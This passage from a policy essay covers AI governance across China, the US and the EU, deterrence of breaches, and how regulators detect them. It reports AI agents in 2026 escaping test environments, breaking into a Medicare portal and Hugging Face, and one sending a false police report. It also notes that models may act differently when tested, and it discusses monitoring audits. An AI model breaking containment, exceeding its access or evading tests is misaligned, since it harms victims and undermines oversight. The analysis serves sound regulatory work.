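China's main binding rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must keep illegal content out of the output, and providers able to influence public opinion must also undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms. The rules don't cover models that a company develops but does not offer to the Chinese public. The government's AI safety framework of September 2025 lists the misuse of biological, chemical and nuclear knowledge as a risk, but it is voluntary.

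A Chinese company can face closer official checks for a chatbot that discusses politics than for publishing a model with extensive knowledge of virology. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, reports that leading Chinese models match Western ones on tests of dangerous biological knowledge but have much weaker safeguards.

The Chinese government could almost certainly change this. It controls the companies' licences and can already restrict exports of technology. In 2020, during the dispute over selling TikTok, it added certain recommendation algorithms to its list of restricted exports. It could do the same for model weights, though that would undermine the open-weight releases that have won Chinese companies users worldwide.

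DNA suppliers may be easier to regulate. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's synthesis providers at about 34%, but the survey behind that number is hard to identify. The figure also counts companies, so it is a poor guide to how much DNA they sell. GenScript and a subsidiary of BGI, both large suppliers, belong to an international group whose members promise to screen orders and customers. ChinaTalk also says that some sections of China's Biosecurity Law could plausibly support a screening requirement.

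### The US-China dialogue

On 25 September 2026 the White House announced that Trump and President Xi Jinping had agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. Before the summit, Bessent had named uncontrolled AI agents and cyberattacks by non-state groups among the risks under discussion, according to Arab 48's *واشنطن وبكين تفتحان قناة اتصال لحوادث "الذكاء الفائق* (2026). On 10 November he said he also expected the two sides to compare methods of testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

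Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent reported an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. According to Chinese state media, Xi called for the two countries to prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). The next day Trump announced "joint guardrails" but didn't say what they would contain or when they would be negotiated (KJZZ, *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results*, 2026). The two presidents are due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

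Neither government's public account of the talks mentions biological risk, DNA screening or verification. An exchange of testing methods could well include biology, since developers already run biology tests. The incident channel looks less useful for addressing biological risk. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, nobody had said publicly who would staff it or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Analysts interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* thought both countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents and then agree on a threshold for sharing them. They expected the channel to focus on events such as an AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. A test showing that a new model can design viruses would probably not trigger an alert.

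ChinaTalk argues for adding synthesis screening to the agenda. It distinguishes steps that are safe only if both sides take them, such as limits on missiles, from steps that each side would want to take anyway. If the United States limited its AI models while China secretly did not, it could lose its lead. If the United States screened DNA orders and China did not, Americans would still be somewhat safer, at little expense. China has its own reasons to screen, since its government does not want the next pandemic to start there. This argument seems right, and it makes screening a more promising subject for agreement than model weights or computing power, where each government suspects the other of trying to get ahead.

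### One model in three countries

Suppose a Chinese company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10²⁵ operations in a Malaysian data centre. Its French subsidiary then publishes the weights, and somebody in Ohio downloads them and fine-tunes the model to help with virology.

Training the model in 90 days takes about 9,600 H100 chips. Malaysia can order the data centre to allow inspections or stop the run. Its trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA. China can order the company to stop. The United States can forbid the supplier to ship chips without a licence. It can also demand that the operator get a licence, and threaten to cut off future chips if it doesn't. The European Commission has little authority until the company plans to offer the model in Europe.

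Once the subsidiary publishes the weights, the Commission can fine the company, demand test results, require it to reduce the risks and ask it to withdraw the model. The company now has assets in France, so it has to take a fine seriously. China can still give orders to the parent company. The American state laws impose no duties, because the model is below their threshold of 10²⁶ operations. No government can make everyone around the world who has downloaded the weights delete them.

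Only American authorities can give orders to the person in Ohio, and they need evidence of a crime before they can search the computer or demand records from a cloud company. China and France could only ask the United States for help. Under the Commission's guidelines, somebody who modifies a model generally becomes its new provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original computation. Here a third would be 10²⁵ operations, more than any home computer could perform.

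If the person then orders DNA from a supplier in Shenzhen, only China can require the supplier to screen the order, unless Congress makes screening a condition of selling to Americans. Three governments could have stopped the training run, but only one has power over the person who fine-tuned the resulting model, and that government is probably unaware of them.

### What would settle the point

The best test of whether conditions on market access work on foreign developers would be a European Commission case against a company that has no European office and publishes the weights of a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Such conditions can work even for open weights if the company appoints a representative and hands over its test results, but not if it adds a clause excluding Europe and downloads continue as before.

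For chips, the 90-day deadline falls on 17 February 2027. The number of data centres that apply for licences or drop Chinese customers will show whether the threat of losing future supplies works on foreign operators. It will take longer to learn whether Chinese developers fall behind as a result. If they don't, it will be harder to tell why, since they might be using smuggled chips, domestic chips or more efficient methods.

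A test of DNA screening would be cheaper. With permission from the authorities in each country, researchers could place the same harmless but suspicious-looking orders with suppliers in the United States, Europe and China before an American screening law takes effect, and again a year later. If foreign suppliers that sell to Americans became stricter while those that sell only at home did not, that would be good evidence that access to the American market had led suppliers abroad to follow the law. The results would also show how many suppliers could be bound only by a treaty or their own government.

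## Whether breaches can be detected and punished

A government with full authority over a developer still has to find out when the developer breaks a rule. In 2026, several AI agents (models that use software tools to carry out tasks on their own) broke into other organisations' computers. Their developers took between about a week and a few months to notice. None of these incidents involved biology, but they are the best evidence so far of how soon outsiders would learn about a serious failure at an AI company.

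### When a penalty deters

The condition p × S > G comes from the economist Gary Becker's *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Becker also allowed for people who dislike or enjoy risk, but the simple version applies to anyone who cares only about the average result. He noted that catching offenders is expensive while collecting fines is cheap, so a government can save money by catching few offenders and fining them heavily, provided they can pay.

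Suppose a firm with a turnover of €50 billion could gain €300 million by skipping a required risk assessment and releasing a model early. The maximum fine under the EU's AI Act, 3% of turnover, would be €1.5 billion, so it would deter the firm if the chance of detection were above 20%. If the firm expects to be fined only a fifth of the maximum, €300 million, it would be no worse off than if it had complied, even if it were certain to be caught.

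Suppose that a law forbids selling models with their safeguards removed, and that someone with €20,000 in assets could make €2,000 by doing so. A fine can't take more than the €20,000, so the chance of detection has to be above 10% for a fine to deter the sale. If the chance is one in 1,000, the expected loss is only €20. Prison can raise the penalty beyond what a person owns, but at those odds it would deter the seller only if they considered the sentence worse than losing €2 million.

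The break-ins of 2026 fit this model only partly, because nobody at the companies seems to have decided to break into anything. The companies did decide how much to spend on containing and monitoring their agents, and when to tell the victims. Penalties can influence both decisions, but a badly designed penalty encourages companies to hide breaches. If a hidden breach has a 10% chance of discovery and would then cost the firm €1.5 billion, hiding it costs €150 million on average. The firm saves money by reporting itself only if the penalty after a report is below €150 million. Australia, which is planning a reporting law, apparently intends to give companies that report promptly some protection from penalties, according to Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

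### Six ways a breach comes to light

| Route | What it can reveal | Who controls access |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Self-reporting | Anything in the company's own logs, including failures during tests | The company |
| Outside audit | Whether the records and systems examined match the company's safety plan | The company, within whatever limits a contract or statute sets |
| Evaluators inside the company | Unreleased models and day-to-day safety decisions | The company, unless a law guarantees entry |
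| Whistleblowers | Concealment and motives, which logs rarely show | The employee, who may lose a job |
| Government testing | What a particular model can do | The developer for most closed models, nobody for published weights |
| Harm in the world | The damage, though not always whose model caused it | The victim |

The company controls the first three routes unless a law requires otherwise. Illinois will require a yearly audit, but a company can prepare for it. An evaluator working inside the company may notice a problem the week it happens. But without a right to tell the regulator, the evaluator can report the problem only to the company, which may already know about it.

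OpenAI and Anthropic both used the non-profit METR to analyse incidents involving their agents. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since included METR in its inquiry, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). The inquiry could give officials findings the companies never published, but it could also make companies more reluctant to give evaluators access.

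Employees can tell a regulator things that no log contains, such as that a manager ignored a warning. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for firms that build on other companies' models. Protection against dismissal is less consistent. California's SB 53 mainly protects employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so an engineer on another team who notices a problem may have to rely on more general laws. The lawyer Jonathan Tam describes Connecticut's law on frontier AI as narrower than its neighbours' and focused on internal risk reporting and whistleblower protection. Neither state offers whistleblowers a reward like the False Claims Act's.

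Government testers can examine published weights without anyone's permission, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2. For closed models they usually need the developer's cooperation, although the AI Act lets the European Commission demand access. Models may behave differently when they detect a test, so a good result doesn't guarantee good behaviour in use.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026 an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models was working on a question about medical spending in Australia. It tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. Then, early on 19 June, Australian time, it broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Neither OpenAI nor the government found evidence that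 the agent had reached patient records.

Stone (2026) reports in *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup* that OpenAI says it discovered the break-in on 11 August, 54 days after it happened. Its security team found it while looking back through "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". OpenAI told no one in Australia for another 30 days, then emailed an address where Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, collects security tips from the public. Nobody read the email for almost 36 hours. The agency confirmed the flaw five days after the email arrived, and the prime minister's office learned of the incident after nine days.

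A law requiring a report within 72 hours of discovery would have cut the 30 days to three, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed. To shorten that period, the law would also have to require companies to check promptly what their agents have done.

OpenAI has faced no legal penalty in Australia. In September, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an inquiry would examine whether the company could face criminal charges, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI's Breach of Australian Health Department Website Prompts Rebuke From Prime Minister* (2026). By November, charges looked unlikely. Qubit's *Ausztrália AI-hatóságot állít fel* (2026) cites Australian reporting that OpenAI probably committed no offence under current law, though Arab 48 says this is unclear. The federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. The government could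 presumably have reported one itself, since the victim was a government agency.

The Australian government plans a regulator that can impose fines, and intends to introduce the legislation in 2027. It has accepted 18 recommendations from a rapid review of the OpenAI Medicare breach. One is to consider compulsory reporting of "misaligned behaviour" as well as cyber incidents, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026). Such a rule could also cover dangerous failures in biology that have not yet hurt anyone. OpenAI and Anthropic told parliament in October that they would welcome a law on reporting break-ins by their agents, and acknowledged that they currently decide whether to tell victims, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

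Another recommendation is to consider a "failure to prevent" offence. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* explains that a company would be guilty if a model it developed did something harmful and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent it. Prosecutors would not have to prove that anyone intended a break-in. The AI researcher Toby Walsh argues that fines don't deter rich technology companies and that executives should face criminal liability. Executives would certainly take the threat of prison seriously, however large their company's revenue, but it would not make hidden breaches easier to find.

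### Hugging Face and Anthropic's tests

Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, noticed an attack by OpenAI's agents before OpenAI did. On 9 July, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, an agent used a previously unknown software flaw to escape its test environment and reach the internet, according to Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic*. OpenAI's technical report dates the attack on Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, but OpenAI did not find that its agents were probably responsible until 20 July.

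Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, but few victims could do the same. Services Australia apparently didn't know about its break-in until OpenAI emailed it. Harm therefore reveals a breach quickly only when the victim has good security staff.

The disclosure also seems to have prompted Anthropic to check its own records. It reviewed more than 140,000 test runs and found three incidents in which its Claude models had reached other organisations' live systems. Misconfigured test environments had let the models connect to the internet. Anthropic disclosed the incidents on 30 July, and Anadolu Agency reported that they dated back to April.

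An ordinary spot check would probably have missed all three incidents. If each took place in a single run, an auditor who examined 1,000 of the 140,000 runs at random would have had about a 2% chance of finding any of them. For a 90% chance, the auditor would have had to examine about 75,000 runs. People cannot read that many logs, so companies have to search all their logs automatically.

More incidents came out in the autumn. Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent a false report of a murder to the Philadelphia police in July, according to Infobae. The record shows that serious failures can go unnoticed for months, even at companies that log what their agents do. But nobody can calculate the probability of detection from it, because it includes only the incidents that someone found.

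### What the EU and the FTC have done

The EU's AI Office began using its new enforcement powers about three weeks after they took effect. On 24 August 2026 it sent its first formal requests for information to providers of general-purpose models, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according to Mätzler, whose firm represents such providers. In October the office was asking OpenAI and Anthropic about security, outside evaluation and how they monitor the use of their models. It had judged their voluntary disclosures insufficient, Euronews reported (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026)). The AI Act allows fines for misleading answers.

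The Commission may not have the power to punish the break-ins themselves. The AI Act generally exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and these agents escaped during tests. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports a Commission official's argument that the Act applies once a model leaves its test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading makes practical sense, since models in testing may have fewer safeguards than those on sale. But some lawyers think the Act's text doesn't support it, and no court has ruled on the question.

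The Commission could also treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research, according to people quoted in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. They expected formal proceedings in December 2026 or January 2027. A Commission spokesperson would confirm only that officials had requested information and were assessing the replies. Four months without a fine isn't slow for the Commission, which took nearly two years to fine the social network X under the Digital Services Act, another EU law on large technology companies.

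The FTC has moved at a similar pace. It started its inquiry in the summer, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, and made it public on 30 September. On 14 October it sent Anthropic and OpenAI demands of about 50 pages each for documents on security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. An FTC spokesperson told Curi (2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*) that people at other AI companies had received similar demands. By 4 November the agency had announced no formal action against either company.

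The FTC polices unfair or deceptive business practices. It may have a good case if a company told customers that its tests were secure when they weren't, but a break-in at an organisation that was never a customer is harder to treat as an unfair or deceptive practice. The FTC also usually can't fine a company for a first violation. It can obtain an order, and then seek fines if the company breaks it. Facebook accepted such an order in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it.

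A federal task force that the FTC's chairman helps lead has told all AI companies to report security incidents immediately, according to Infobae. It is unclear what would happen to a company that didn't. Congress may uncover more, as Lau and colleagues report that the incoming Democratic majority and outside groups want to examine how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The details of OpenAI's email came out in a similar way, after an Australian senator asked for documents and a minister tabled almost 100 pages of them.

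### What an inspector can verify

An inspector in a pathogen laboratory can open the freezer, count the vials and test what is in them, then compare the results with the inventory and check who has used the key. These checks can fail, as the uncounted accidents under the Select Agent Program showed, and somebody could have grown an extra sample. But hiding that sample requires cold storage and equipment, and the sample may make someone ill.

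Inspectors can easily identify a model's weights, but it is almost impossible for them to count the copies. They can calculate a hash, a short code derived from a file, to confirm that the model on a company's servers is exactly the one evaluators tested. Changing even one weight will almost certainly change the hash. But the hash can't show that no other copy exists. A stolen model is also harder to notice than a vial missing from a freezer, because copying the model leaves the original in place. If the thief fine-tunes the copy, its hash will no longer match the original's.

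An inspector can't tell what a model can do by looking at its weights. Tests can show that it has a dangerous ability but can't prove that it lacks one, because a better prompt or more fine-tuning might bring the ability out. A laboratory inspector has a similar problem with an unfamiliar virus, but most vials in a registered laboratory contain organisms scientists already know something about.

An inspector can check what a company does with its models. Access records show who could copy the weights, and computing bills show roughly how much training took place. Legislators should consider what inspectors can check when they write the rules. A duty to keep every agent's logs for a year and search them within a week is easy to check, but a duty to make sure that no model can help a terrorist is hard to check, and a company might break it without knowing.

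### Monitoring large developers

The most useful audit would test the company's monitoring. An auditor could plant 50 fake break-ins among the company's test runs, without warning the security team, and count how many are flagged. If 45 are flagged, the detection rate is about 90%, with a margin of error from about 78% to 97%. Real incidents may be harder to spot than staged ones, so the true rate is probably lower. A regulator would still learn much more from this test than from a certificate that monitoring exists. NIST plans to test DNA suppliers in a similar way.

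A regulator also needs sources of information that the company can't block. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an employee reports a breach and an independent 20% chance that a victim does. The chance of detection is then 28% (1 − 0.9 × 0.8), even if the company says nothing. That is above the 20% needed to deter the firm with €50 billion in turnover, provided the regulator would impose the full fine. Better protection and rewards for whistleblowers would make employees more likely to report breaches. Evaluators inside the company could add a third chance of detection if the law let them inspect any log they chose and report directly to the regulator, and barred the company from removing them for doing so.

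These measures need skilled people. When Australia announced its plan, the head of the country's computing society asked where the country would find the people to carry it out. Evaluators have to understand models well enough to notice what is missing, and AI companies can pay them far more than a regulator can.

Audits and evaluators would be less effective at the small biology company. It has only a few dozen staff, so an anonymous whistleblower would soon be identified. But if the company publishes dangerous weights, it does so openly because it wants people to find and use them, as do most foreign companies that release open-weight models. A rule against publishing certain models would therefore be easy to police at release, although collecting a fine from a foreign company would still be hard. The American company does not currently break any such rule.

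### The individual at home

None of this raises the chance of catching someone who fine-tunes a downloaded model on a personal computer, where there are no company logs, auditors or colleagues. A government could in theory require monitoring software on every computer powerful enough to run a large model, but that would mean watching millions of innocent people, and anyone with a reason to hide could disable the software or use an older machine.

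The person is more likely to be detected when they need something from someone else. A cloud company that looked might notice a customer running a model without safeguards, and a DNA supplier can check an order. RAND proposes combining such warnings but cautions that several of its measures lose their effectiveness if the United States acts alone. Police may also hear from a worried relative or find the person through an online conversation. These methods depend on what the person buys or says, so they would work much the same way if the person had learned the biology from a textbook.

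Someone who fine-tunes a model only for private use may never be detected, so banning this would deter almost no one, however harsh the sentence.
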